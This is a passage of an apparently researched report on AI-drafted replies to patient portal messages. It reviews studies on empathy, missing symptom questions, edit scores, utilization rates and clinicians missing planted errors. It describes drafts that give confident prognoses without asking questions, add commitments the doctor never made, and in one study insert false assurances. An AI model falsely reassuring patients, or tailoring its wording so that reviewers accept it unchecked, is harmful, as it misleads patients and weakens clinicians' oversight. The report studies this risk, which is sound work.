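Laws and professional guidance leave it to the reviewer to check the comforting sentences in a draft reply. The difficulty of that job depends on what the drafts contain and what they omit that a clinician would have written. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' replies, and readers often judged them more empathetic. Studying false reassurance requires sorting the sentences by function, because length and general impressions are poor measures of it.

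### The Dartmouth study

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to primary care messages at Dartmouth Health, a rural hospital system. They presented the results at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They took 610,000 portal messages from 2020 to 2024 and matched each patient's opening message with the clinician's written answer, which produced 146,000 conversations involving 10,105 patients. They used about 144,000 of these conversations to train some of the models, so the comparison itself uses 700 messages.

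The researchers interviewed physicians and nurses about what a good reply contains, and labeled sentences in replies that clinicians had sent. With help from 13 clinicians in all, they settled on eight themes to look for: empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medicines, medical assessment (such as explaining a test result or a likely cause), medical planning, logistics, care coordination and "contingency planning" (their term for safety-net advice).

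The researchers then assembled three sets of messages and replies. The first has 300 real messages with the replies that 196 clinicians had sent at the time. The second has another 300 real messages, and four primary care nurses wrote what they would say in reply if they had unlimited time. The third has 100 partly synthetic messages, which the researchers could publish without exposing patients, and clinicians also answered these as if they had unlimited time. For the second and third sets, the clinicians typed their replies into a form with a separate box for each theme.

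Six models wrote drafts. Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3, each with about eight billion parameters, were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The others were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS, which answered only the partly synthetic messages. Unadapted models received the patient's message, a summary of the chart and an instruction to respond as the patient's doctor.

The hospital did not allow the six models to be used on live messages, and the researchers generated every draft for the study. No patient received a draft, and no clinician edited one while caring for a patient. News coverage has nonetheless given the impression that patients at the hospital were getting AI-drafted replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the university's announcement, describes a study of "an online patient portal that uses AI to draft responses".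 Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reported that the researchers had evaluated drafts from the portal system as well as from the six models.

### Sympathy and explanations, but few questions

The table gives the percentage of replies that contained each kind of sentence. The last column is the average percentage for the three small models, without adaptation, across all three sets.

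| Theme | Replies clinicians really sent | Nurses with unlimited time | Clinicians answering partly synthetic messages | Clinicians' average | Unadapted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 81 | 76 | 99 | 85 | 94 |
| Symptom questions | 5 | 23 | 79 | 36 | 2 |
| Medication questions | 2 | 9 | 79 | 30 | 5 |
| Medical assessment | 38 | 31 | 33 | 34 | 89 |
| Medical planning | 27 | 24 | 5 | 19 | 82 |
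| Logistics | 42 | 51 | 75 | 56 | 59 |
| Care coordination | 58 | 67 | 11 | 45 | 78 |
| Safety-net advice | 3 | 7 | 56 | 22 | 18 |

On average, the models expressed empathy in 94% of drafts, compared with 85% of clinicians' messages. They gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians, but asked about symptoms in only 2%, compared with 36%. Safety-net advice appeared in 18% of drafts and 22% of clinicians' messages. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said in NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) that clinicians usually ask questions to narrow down a diagnosis, while models tend to go straight to a cause.

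The clinicians' averages combine sets of replies that differ widely, though. In the replies they had actually sent, clinicians asked about symptoms only 5% of the time and gave safety-net advice only 3% of the time. The averages are high mainly because of the partly synthetic set, in which a box on the form prompted clinicians for each. So the drafts ask fewer questions than clinicians describe as good practice, but busy clinicians seldom ask them in writing either.

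The models' drafts contained assessments far more often than busy clinicians' replies to the same kinds of message. Assessments appeared in 89% of drafts and symptom questions in only 2%, so at least 87% of drafts contained an assessment without asking about symptoms. The same was true of at most 38% of the replies clinicians sent. More than half of the clinicians' replies contained neither an assessment nor a symptom question, and many of those told the patient about some further contact instead. Not every assessment calls for a question, since some patients were only asking what a test result meant.

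These percentages come from an automatic classifier that gave each sentence one label. The researchers tested it on 50 sentences, all written by one of the small models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 1.00 for symptom questions and 0.94 for empathy but only 0.67 for assessment and for safety-net advice. Labeling errors could easily explain the small difference in safety-net advice, but the gap in assessments is too wide for that.

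### Why comfort without questions can mislead

Explaining a symptom depends on facts that the patient may not have mentioned. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The draft suggested that the medicine might require her to adjust her diet. A physician asked instead whether she could be pregnant. The draft's advice may be reasonable for patients whose nausea comes from the drug. But if this patient is pregnant, the advice gives her a harmless explanation and a reason to stop looking for another one.

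A sentence that is true of most patients can mislead in the same way. For example, "this usually settles" would mislead the dizzy woman if she had fainted. If she hadn't mentioned the faint in her message, a reviewer who compared the draft with the message would find nothing wrong.

Asking "Have you fainted?" would bring that fact out and tell her that fainting matters, which she may not know. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google, with 163 participants, in which a chatbot's questions brought out details that people might not volunteer or know to share. Participants valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. But a turn with a chatbot takes seconds, whereas a question sent through a portal may delay advice by a day. A worried clinician may do better to telephone.

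The Dartmouth models are no longer current, and newer ones may be better at detecting missing information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 50 health conversations after deleting the second half of the user's last message. An answer counted as safe if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. Two independent clinicians reviewed a sample of 50 answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged 52% of them safe, and the other 70%.

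Those percentages are hard to interpret because some of the deletions removed nothing important. When Afrasyab looked only at the 28 answers to clinical questions that did lack relevant information, the clinicians approved 46% and 68%. The models answered users directly, without a patient's chart, so the results don't give an error rate for drafting tools. They do suggest that confident answers to incomplete messages remained common in mid-2026.

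### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing a draft would need. Their content-level edit-F1 score compares a draft with a reply that a clinician wrote to the same message. A language model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for content in the draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite. If it finds some, that counts as a match. If it doesn't, the clinician would have to add the sentence. Any sentences left over in the draft count as deletions. The score is then calculated as follows:

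- Precision = matches ÷ (matches + deletions), the share of the draft that the clinician could keep.
- Recall = matches ÷ (matches + additions), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers.
- Edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

Take the invented draft to the dizzy woman, which has four sentences: sympathy, "this is very common and usually settles", praise for listening to her body, and the claim that the doctor is keeping a close eye on her. Suppose her nurse would have written five sentences:

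> I'm sorry you've been so dizzy. Have you fainted or fallen? What is your blood pressure at home? I'll phone you this afternoon. If you faint or have chest pain, call an ambulance.

Only the sympathetic sentence matches. The nurse would delete the draft's other three sentences and add four, so precision is 1/4 (0.25) and recall is 1/5 (0.20). The edit-F1 score is 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.22.

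Now suppose a second nurse had answered instead:

> I'm sorry you're feeling dizzy. Has it improved since you stopped the pill? Have you started any other medicines? Please come in tomorrow morning so we can check your pulse.

When this reply is used as a draft for the first nurse, it also has one match, three deletions and four additions. It therefore gets the same score, 0.22, even though one draft leaves the patient falsely reassured and the other is meant to find out what is wrong.

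Real clinicians differ from one another about as much as the invented nurses do. In the Dartmouth study, a physician and two nurses each answered the same 40 messages. The researchers treated each clinician's reply as a draft for the other two, and the average edit-F1 score across the 240 comparisons was 0.24. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the eight themes, scored 0.26 on the partly synthetic messages. Claude scored 0.25 without that prompt.

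A clinician would rewrite about as much of a colleague's reply as of an AI draft, so an edit is not proof of an error. The result of 0.26 looks poor on its own because it means a clinician would rewrite most of the draft. In one published example, a patient complained of weakness. One clinician asked where the weakness was, whether it came and went, and whether the patient had checked their blood pressure. Another asked about fever, weight loss and abdominal pain. Both told the patient to make an appointment and listed symptoms that called for emergency care. Few of their sentences match, but neither reply would have falsely reassured the patient.

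Clinicians also disagreed about safety-net advice. None of the 40 messages received it from all three clinicians, and 47% received it from none of them. Some clinicians told the researchers that such advice burdens patients more than it helps them. A reviewer with that view would not add it to a draft and might delete it if it were already there.

The best model's drafts differ from a colleague's replies despite the similar scores. Gemini's drafts covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, compared with 25% for a colleague's reply, but the clinician could keep only 20% of the draft, compared with 26% of the colleague's reply. The model covered more by writing a lot that the clinician didn't want, and the reviewer has to read and judge every surplus sentence. Dartmouth presents 26% as a reduction in editing, although the study didn't measure time or real edits. The score also weights all sentences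 equally, so deleting "I hope this helps" counts as much as adding "Have you fainted?"

A more forgiving version of the score counts a match when the draft and the reply contain the same kind of sentence. The larger models also fell short on questions by this measure. On symptom questions, unadapted Gemini scored 0.16, GPT-OSS 0.42 and Claude 0.49, while clinicians scored 0.80 against one another. Describing the themes in the prompt raised the models' scores to between 0.71 and 0.87, so the models left out questions partly because of how they were prompted. For medical assessment, all three models scored 0.50 with either prompt. A model would get that score by putting an assessment in every draft when clinicians include one in a third of their replies.

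Results also depend on the drafting system. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, compared Epic's drafts for 51 real patient messages with drafts by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had access to more of the patients' records. Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing their source. They judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the other two models' drafts. The largest differences were in completeness and empathy.

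The Mayo raters agreed much more about empathy than about correctness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.61 for empathy and 0.25 for correctness. If clinicians with the chart open disagree this much about whether a draft is correct, one clinician's judgment that it needs no editing is weak evidence that its reassurance is justified.

### What counts of emotion leave out

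Burns, Bice and colleagues looked more closely at emotional wording in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026). They took 100 questions, ten from each of ten specialties, that patients had paid physicians to answer on iCliniq, a telehealth website. In May 2025 they put the same questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with no special instructions. Two coders then labeled each sentence as neutral or as expressing anger, compassion, fear, guilt, hope or sadness, and ranked the labels by how much of the reply they covered.

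Neutral information ranked first in all 100 physicians' replies and in 99 from each chatbot. Compassion ranked second in 80 of ChatGPT's replies, 57 of the physicians' and 51 of Gemini's, but these differences were not statistically significant. However, the test left out the 13 questions that physicians had answered with no emotion, where the contrast with ChatGPT was greatest. Fear ranked second in 33 of Gemini's replies and only 10 of the physicians', while hope ranked second in 17 of the physicians' replies and only 5 of ChatGPT's.

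The chatbots also wrote much more, with ChatGPT averaging 477 words and Gemini 889, compared with 194 for physicians. The ranking uses each emotion's share of the reply, so a long answer can contain several times as much sympathy as a short one and still rank the same. A physician might write "I understand your concern", while one chatbot told a patient, "You're absolutely right to be concerned", and praised them for looking into the problem. The physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, whereas the chatbots usually listed possible explanations with an occasional question in between.

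Burns and colleagues did not check whether these answers were correct, and their labels can miss reassurance. Their codebook includes "Sounds like you will be fine" in an example of neutral, fact-based text. A patient would probably find that sentence comforting, but it is not counted as emotional content.

Automated fact-checking can miss false reassurance. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, had language models rewrite doctors' replies to 163 messages from prostate cancer patients so that they sounded more empathetic. Two urologists read one model's versions and flagged 32 for possible fabrications or inaccuracies. In 13 of these, the model had added a follow-up recommendation that the doctor hadn't made. Two contained false assurance. An automated check detected 29 of the 32 problems but only one of the two false assurances.

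Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the check's design makes such misses likely. It begins by extracting medical facts from a reply, and its instructions exclude emotional support. The example given to the model discards "Don't worry, we'll get through this together" and keeps the X-ray result and the antibiotic dose. "Don't worry" therefore goes unchecked, although whether a patient should worry is a medical question. The emotion count can also miss reassurance that looks like information.

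The Dartmouth labels have a similar weakness. Their example of empathy, "You've been doing a great job with your tapering", counts whether or not the patient is reducing the dose safely. "You did the right thing by listening to your body" would probably count too, even if stopping the beta-blocker had put the woman in danger. The larger models all scored 0.99 for empathy on the partly synthetic messages, but 99% of clinicians' replies to those messages contained some empathy, so a program that added "I'm so sorry" to every draft would have done about as well.

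## What hospitals' records show about how drafts are used and edited

Hospitals' records show part of what busy clinicians do when a draft appears beside a patient's message, which comparisons of texts can't show. Electronic health record software keeps an audit log, a time-stamped list of what each user opens, clicks and sends. Since 2023, researchers have used these logs to measure how often clinicians start from a draft, how much of its wording they keep and how long they take. The logs cover many thousands of real replies, but none of these studies assessed false reassurance.

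### Kept pleasantries and changed promises

In the summer of 2023, 52 primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health volunteered to try Epic's drafting tool. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues ran the pilot and reported it in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*. They turned the tool on immediately for 25 randomly chosen physicians and three weeks later for the other 27. They also used 70 physicians in the same departments who had not volunteered as a further comparison group.

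With the tool on, physicians' replies were 17.9% longer, and physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to answer. The time they took to write and send the reply did not change significantly. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that physicians read for longer because they had two texts to read instead of one, and that they may have spent some of the extra time looking for fabrications.

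If the physicians looked at the drafts, they seem to have done so quickly. In the group that got the tool first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, whereas most adults would need about 25 seconds just to read a 100-word draft. This doesn't prove that the physicians skimmed, because the figures include replies for which they ignored the draft, and any reading they did after clicking "Start with Draft" counted as writing time.

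The study includes three drafts alongside the replies that physicians sent. Besides the message about a sore elbow, another concerns a patient's prescription, vaccines and upcoming trip to Thailand. The draft wished the patient safe travels and called it good news that the medicine was agreeing with them. It also committed the doctor to writing a prescription for the dose the pharmacy had in stock, adding a vaccine to the chart, and reviewing the records for any tests that were due.

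The physician kept the pleasantries word for word but changed all three commitments. Instead of offering a prescription, the physician asked whether the patient wanted such a high dose, given the risk of side effects. The edited message said the vaccine would go into the chart at the next visit. It also replaced the promise to review the records with a statement that the physician had reviewed them and thought no tests were needed yet.

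That physician either made a claim true or removed it, as the dizzy woman's reviewer would have to do with "The doctor is keeping a close eye on you". Most of the sentences the physician kept, such as the wish for safe travels, contained nothing to check. The approving remark about the medicine was somewhat reassuring, but the physician followed it with a worry about side effects. Only three examples have been published, too few to show how often physicians are this careful.

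Physicians disagreed about the tone. One wrote, "I do really like the 'empathic tone' of the messages", and added that it felt better to send them. Others disliked a tone described in the study as "overly nice", and one complained that messages were "too nice and wordy, but sometimes offered good advice". A physician who rated the tool highly still worried about inaccuracies "that I may miss due to busy workload". The comment about feeling better raises some concern, because if a warm sentence makes a message more pleasant to send, the reviewer has a reason to keep it whether or not it is true.

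### Less burden, but no time saved

Stanford ran its first pilot in July and August 2023, with physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared five weeks with the tool to five weeks without it. The average utilization rate among the 162 clinicians was 20%.

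That average counts every clinician equally, whether they answered five messages or 300. When each reply is counted equally instead, clinicians started from a draft in about 14% of the cases where one was available. Clinicians' rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average.

The clinicians spent no less time reading or writing, but the 73 who answered surveys before and after the pilot reported less burden. Their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale that runs to 4. The pilot had no control group, fewer than half of the clinicians answered both surveys, and the tool's novelty may have made the results look better, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long.

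Lower workload scores could reflect different kinds of saved effort, and the difference matters. One clinician said the drafts helped with "translation", meaning turning medical understanding into language for a patient. A clinician who already knows the answer loses little by handing over that work. Another clinician had to read each draft before starting on the patient's request, to find out whether the draft was even appropriate. That clinician saw the draft's answer before forming one, the reverse of the order Selinger recommends.

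Stanford's clinicians commented on tone more than on any other topic. Of 143 coded comments, 26 were about voice or tone (14 negative, 10 positive) and only nine were about accuracy. Some people wanted longer, more empathetic drafts, and others wanted shorter, more formal ones. Clinicians do notice how drafts sound, but most of these comments concern style, such as a "robotic" voice, and a draft that sounds right can still contain a mistaken prognosis.

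Garcia and colleagues also report "no adverse safety signals". But they measured use, time and survey answers, which would not show whether a patient stayed at home because of a soothing reply. Only a separate audit of the text found errors in the drafts that Stanford's clinicians had used.

### How often clinicians start from a draft

Reported rates of draft use in later deployments range from 12% to 58%. In the New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Soumik Mandal and colleagues examined the audit logs of 75 staff at a large health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff started from a draft 19.4% of the time, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts.

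The New York tool wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a written response. Some of those messages may have needed none, and staff may have handled others by phone, but the drafts still appeared on the screen. If the 19.4% applies to messages that staff answered, only about four in every 100 drafts were used to start a reply. Reviewers who learn that most drafts go unused have good reason to stop reading them closely, and they may then miss problems in the few they do use.

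The New York researchers also compared the text of drafts that staff chose with those they passed over. Staff preferred short, readable and informative drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that staff overall were more likely to use drafts that sounded slightly more human and empathetic, but physicians leaned toward neutral text and support staff toward warmer text. It suggests that future systems might adapt their style to the user's role or past messages.

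That could reduce editing, but it would also make false reassurance less likely to be rejected. A physician who dislikes effusive drafts currently rejects many of them, along with any reassurance they contain. If the system learned to write "likely benign, no action needed" for that physician and "please don't worry, this is very common" for a member of the support staff, each would get false reassurance in the style they are most likely to accept.

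*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several other live deployments. At UW Health, Afshar and colleagues found that 27 physicians used 17.5% of drafts. Rewriting the prompt reduced the number of "thumbs down" ratings but did not increase use. In a follow-up period, after 17 nurses had joined, the rate of use reached 35.8%. Only 2.6% of the drafts were sent with little or no editing.

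In another deployment in the review, English and colleagues found a rate of 12% among 119 nurses, medical assistants, physicians and other clinicians. Nurses were the most likely to recommend the tool, and more than 90% of them believed it improved efficiency, empathy and tone. However, nobody compared the empathy of their replies before and after they started using it.

A larger pilot, *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025), followed 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties from August 2023 to July 2024. Their average rate was 38%.

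The highest rate comes from Groningen in the Netherlands, where 100 physicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, they started 529 of these replies (58%) from the draft. The researchers suspected that some physicians had clicked the wrong button, so they also measured how many of the draft's words remained in the reply. Only 227 of the 529 had at least a 10% match with the draft. That is 25% of all replies, which is much closer to the American figures.

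| Deployment | Reviewers | Utilization rate | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 162 clinicians | 20% | About 14% when every reply counts equally |
| New York | 75 staff | 19.4% | Rose from 12% to 20% as prompts improved |
| UW Health | 27 physicians, later joined by 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | 2.6% of drafts sent with little or no editing |
| English and colleagues | 119 clinicians and assistants | 12% | Nurses the most favorable |
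| Pilot in 13 specialties | 323 clinicians and support staff | 38% | 43% for clinicians, 33% for scheduling staff |
| Groningen | 100 physicians | 58% | 25% of replies matched the draft by 10% or more |

The rates are not strictly comparable because the studies differ in whom they included, which messages received drafts and how they calculated averages. Stanford's tool skipped messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. In Groningen, only physicians who had completed an online course got access. Rates there also varied by specialty, from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopedics, although every specialty used the same prompts.

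A low utilization rate does not show why clinicians passed over drafts. They may have spotted a false prognosis, or they may have found a draft too long for a one-line answer about a refill. Unused drafts can't mislead patients directly, but the rate gives no information about the content of the drafts clinicians did use, which are the ones that reach patients.

### What an audit log can and cannot show

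An audit log reliably records which button a clinician clicked and when. A hospital that stores both the draft and the sent message can also compute the edit distance, which measures how much one text has to change to become the other. Reading times are less certain, because the San Diego and Stanford studies both counted them from when the clinician *last* opened the patient's message. If a doctor reads the dizzy woman's message, spends four minutes in her chart, then returns to the message and clicks "Start with Draft" after ten seconds, the log may show only ten seconds of reading.

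Interruptions distort the times in the other direction, since a clinician who answers the telephone with a message open appears to be reading. Researchers therefore remove extreme values. Stanford discarded times above 50 minutes, while Groningen set limits of ten minutes for reading and six for writing. The six-minute writing limit may also remove some of the most careful replies.

The Groningen researchers used two standard scores to compare drafts with the messages physicians sent. ROUGE-1, as they used it, is roughly the share of the draft's words that reappear in the final message. BLEU-1, which they used for the 10% threshold, is the share of words in one text that match a reference text. The median ROUGE-1 score was 86% for replies that passed the threshold, 58% for replies that began from a draft but fell below it, and 16% for replies that physicians wrote from scratch.

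Those two scores conflict. If 58% of a draft's words typically reappear in a reply, the physician is unlikely to have discarded nearly all of the draft. The share of replies that built on a draft may therefore be between 25% and 58%.

Neither score measures changes in meaning. If a draft says "This is very common and usually settles", a physician who changes "usually" to "rarely" keeps six of the seven words, or 86%, but reverses the prognosis. A physician who only adds "If you faint, call an ambulance" keeps 100% of the draft's words, though the added sentence may be the most important one in the message. By these scores, someone who replaces "I'm so sorry" with "How unpleasant for you" appears to have edited more than either physician.

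In the published Groningen example, the physician supplied sympathy and also changed the medical advice, so it would be misleading to treat such changes as only corrections of tone. A patient recovering from norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft answered in two dry sentences and recommended waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The physician wrote "How annoying that you have had stomach flu", advised waiting four weeks, explained what might follow if the result was high, and ended with "Get well soon!" The San Diego physicians had instead kept the warmth already in the draft and replaced the substance.

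Hospitals' records are hardest to interpret when a comforting sentence is sent unedited. Three nurses might each send the dizzy woman "This is very common and usually settles" exactly as drafted. One has phoned her, learned that she hasn't fainted and checked her recent pulse and blood pressure. Another read the sentence, took it for courtesy and moved on. The third did not read that far. The edit distance is zero in all three cases. The times might differ, but a slow reply could equally mean that the nurse had stepped away from the computer.

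Deletions are just as ambiguous. A nurse who cuts a comforting sentence may have judged it false or merely wordy, so a hospital that counted every deletion as a caught error would overestimate how well its staff review drafts. Someone has to compare the sentence with the chart, and sometimes with what later happened to the patient, to find out whether it was true. Finding out whether the reviewer considered its truth requires asking them or running an experiment with planted errors.

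The Groningen study concludes that drafts can shorten writing time "without compromising the final quality of the responses", and it describes its results as evidence of safe use. But it measured use, overlap and time, and nobody graded the replies. Physicians changed a great deal, which is consistent with careful review, but the figures would look much the same if physicians had been editing mainly for style.

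Ambient AI, a related tool, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. Research suggests that clinicians concentrate on facts when they edit these drafts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders examined clinicians' edits to drafts from 200 visits. Edits most often concerned orders such as tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), medicines (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%), and only 7.2% concerned language style. Clinicians also adjusted how certain a diagnosis sounded.

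If they treated messages to patients the same way, they would examine a comforting sentence only when it looked like a clinical claim. They might accept "This usually settles" as style or recognize it as a prognosis. The analogy is loose, however, because a note is a record for other professionals and contains little sympathy.

### What it costs to correct a draft

In Groningen, physicians who started with a blank reply spent a median of 34 seconds between opening the message and beginning to answer, and 88 seconds writing. Those who made real use of a draft spent 53 seconds before answering and 74 seconds writing. They spent less time writing but more time reading, and the total hardly differed (153 seconds against 157). Physicians who began from a draft and threw most of it away took the longest, at 171 seconds.

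A draft that needs heavy correction is therefore not worth using. Timothy Burdick, one of the Dartmouth researchers, says in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that if a physician has to edit 75% of a message, writing it from scratch might take less time and energy. Physicians who work with Burdick estimate that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages, according to Dartmouth.

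Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarizes a study in which Poursoltan and colleagues examined how physicians modified AI-written messages and how long this took. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits to scheduling details were so frequent that they took the most time in total.

A prognosis such as "this usually settles" is a clinical interpretation, so it is among the statements that take longer to correct. A reviewer can correct an appointment date by glancing at the calendar, but correcting the prognosis may require checking the chart, asking the patient a question and waiting a day for the answer. A hurried reviewer can avoid that work by discarding the draft, which is safe if the new reply is better, or by leaving the sentence in. Time data can't show how often reviewers choose to leave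 it in, because skipping a correction adds no time to the record.

A hospital that wanted to save the most time would fix the scheduling errors first. That might also help with reassurance, by leaving physicians more attention for the prognosis. But reviewers tend to become less alert as errors get rarer.

The largest study of live drafting measures how long patients wait for a reply. Researchers at Columbia University Irving Medical Center analyzed 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that turnaround time rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced Epic's tool in December 2024, but was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

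Yesil concludes that the tool can slow communication unless clinicians engage with it. But the study was observational, and clinicians chose which drafts to use. They may have used them mostly for simple messages that they would have answered quickly anyway. Turnaround time could also have risen for another reason, such as growing numbers of messages. The two results therefore don't show that using more drafts would make the whole hospital faster.

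The share of replies that clinicians sent outside working hours did not change significantly overall. It fell by 3.67 percentage points for questions about test results that arrived during the day, but rose by 4.52 points for messages that arrived off-hours. Yesil attributes the rise to ready-made drafts making it easy to answer from home. The after-hours results were sensitive to how the researchers defined working hours.

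A quick reply can protect a patient, since asking whether she has fainted is more useful on the evening she writes than two days later. But a clinician replying from home can also easily send a draft without opening her chart. The study did not measure whether evening replies were less accurate, and a faster reply counts as a benefit whether it asks a useful question or falsely reassures her that "this usually settles".

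### When the reviewer does not know the patient

One San Diego physician used drafts most when covering for colleagues, because the physician did not know those patients well and had less need to customize the messages. This is understandable, but it also means the drafts had the most influence on messages to patients the reviewer knew little about.

A covering doctor can check a drug dose in the chart as well as anyone, but may have to ask a colleague whether "The doctor is keeping a close eye on you" is true. A doctor who knows the dizzy woman may remember facts that may not be in the chart, such as that she plays down her symptoms or has stopped other medicines before. But a doctor who has heard her complain of dizziness for years may also be too quick to accept "this is very common", while a stranger would have to read her history first.

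At Stanford, the staff who reviewed drafts differed by department. In gastroenterology, ten nurses sent about 2,500 replies during the pilot, more than twice as many as the department's 58 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants combined. The nurses also used drafts more often, in 29% of replies where one was available. As a result, nurses accounted for about seven in eight of the drafts used in gastroenterology. In primary care, physicians and other prescribing clinicians accounted for more than nine in ten.

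The studies don't agree on which roles use drafts most. Stanford's eight primary care pharmacists had the highest average rate, 44%, and its four primary care nurses the lowest, 11%. In the pilot across 13 specialties, clinicians used drafts more often than scheduling staff, but support staff saved more time, 23 seconds per message compared with three for clinicians. Several of these groups are very small. Each role also answers different kinds of messages, so a pharmacist answering a question about a refill may get better drafts than a nurse answering one about dizziness.

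The time support staff saved could come from typing less or from changing less of each draft. The difference hardly matters when a message confirms an appointment, because a warm sentence about looking forward to seeing the patient can't do much harm. It matters a great deal when the message describes a symptom, because the staff with the least medical training may then be deciding whether "this usually settles" is true. Support staff in New York preferred warmer drafts, which is a reason to study how they handle such messages, though nobody has shown that they approve more false reassurance than physicians do.

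Hospitals could learn more from records they already hold if they reported draft use separately for the clinician the patient wrote to, covering clinicians and support staff, and broke down each group's use by type of message. An overall utilization rate of 20% doesn't show whether drafts about new symptoms went mainly to people able to judge them.

### Messages that no clinician reads first

None of these deployments sent drafts to patients automatically. In Groningen, the software prevented physicians from sending a draft immediately, and the hospital made review mandatory. The hospital had also told the model not to give medical advice, to comply with European rules on medical devices. Some clinicians would like less oversight, including a San Diego physician who hoped for a time when "minimal supervision would be needed". But Burdick expects that physicians will always have to oversee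 portal replies.

Automating the questions is a more limited step than automating the answers. Burdick and the Dartmouth researchers are developing PortalPal, a system meant to automate some of the follow-up with patients to get more information. Such a system could ask the dizzy woman whether she has fainted, which drafts usually fail to do. The question itself offers little false comfort. But if she answers "yes, twice" at midnight and nobody reads it until morning, she may think the clinic knows about her blackouts and is not worried.

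Hippocratic AI's chatbot Linda telephones patients after a hospital stay, so no clinician can approve its sentences before the patient hears them. Checks on such a system have to come before the call, through testing and instructions; during it, through software that can interrupt or bring in a human; or afterward, through reading transcripts, which is too late to stop a false reassurance from reaching the patient.

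The hospital in Groningen tested its system before using it, although it also kept its reviewers. A team of medical and technical experts tried each version of the prompts on at least 20 old patient messages per category, and clinicians judged whether the drafts were correct, harmful or useful. After three to six rounds, six other physicians tested the system for three months in a dummy version of the health record. The early rounds caught some obvious mistakes, such as a translation of "hearing loss" as "no ears".

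Small tests are much worse at finding rare faults than common ones. If one draft in 100 contained a dangerous reassurance, a random sample of 20 drafts would have an 82% chance of including none. The physicians in the dummy record would have had a better chance of finding one only if they had read many more drafts and checked whether the comforting sentences were true.

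## Experiments on whether clinicians catch bad drafts

Experiments can show more than a hospital's logs about how well reviewers check drafts, because the researchers know which drafts are wrong and can count the errors that reviewers correct. Only a few small experiments have done this with patients' messages. In the most direct one, most physicians missed each error, including two that would have falsely reassured a patient. In another, physicians who worked from drafts gave safer answers than physicians who wrote their own.

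### Four bad drafts out of eighteen

Joshua Biro and colleagues at MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, published the most direct test in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit, and sent them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

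For each of the four bad drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the error adequately, according to epocrates. The average physician missed two-thirds of these drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each bad draft unedited.

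That is seven to nine physicians per bad draft, but 13 to 15 left the error in, so at least four changed something in each draft and still missed the problem.

The four errors differ in what they would do to a patient:

- One draft misspelled the name of a medicine. This could confuse a patient, but it would not make anyone less worried.
- Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. It would falsely reassure only if it led a patient to think they were protected when another dose was due.
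- A reply to a patient with signs of a possible blood clot understated the urgency. This is false reassurance, since a clot that reaches the lungs can kill.
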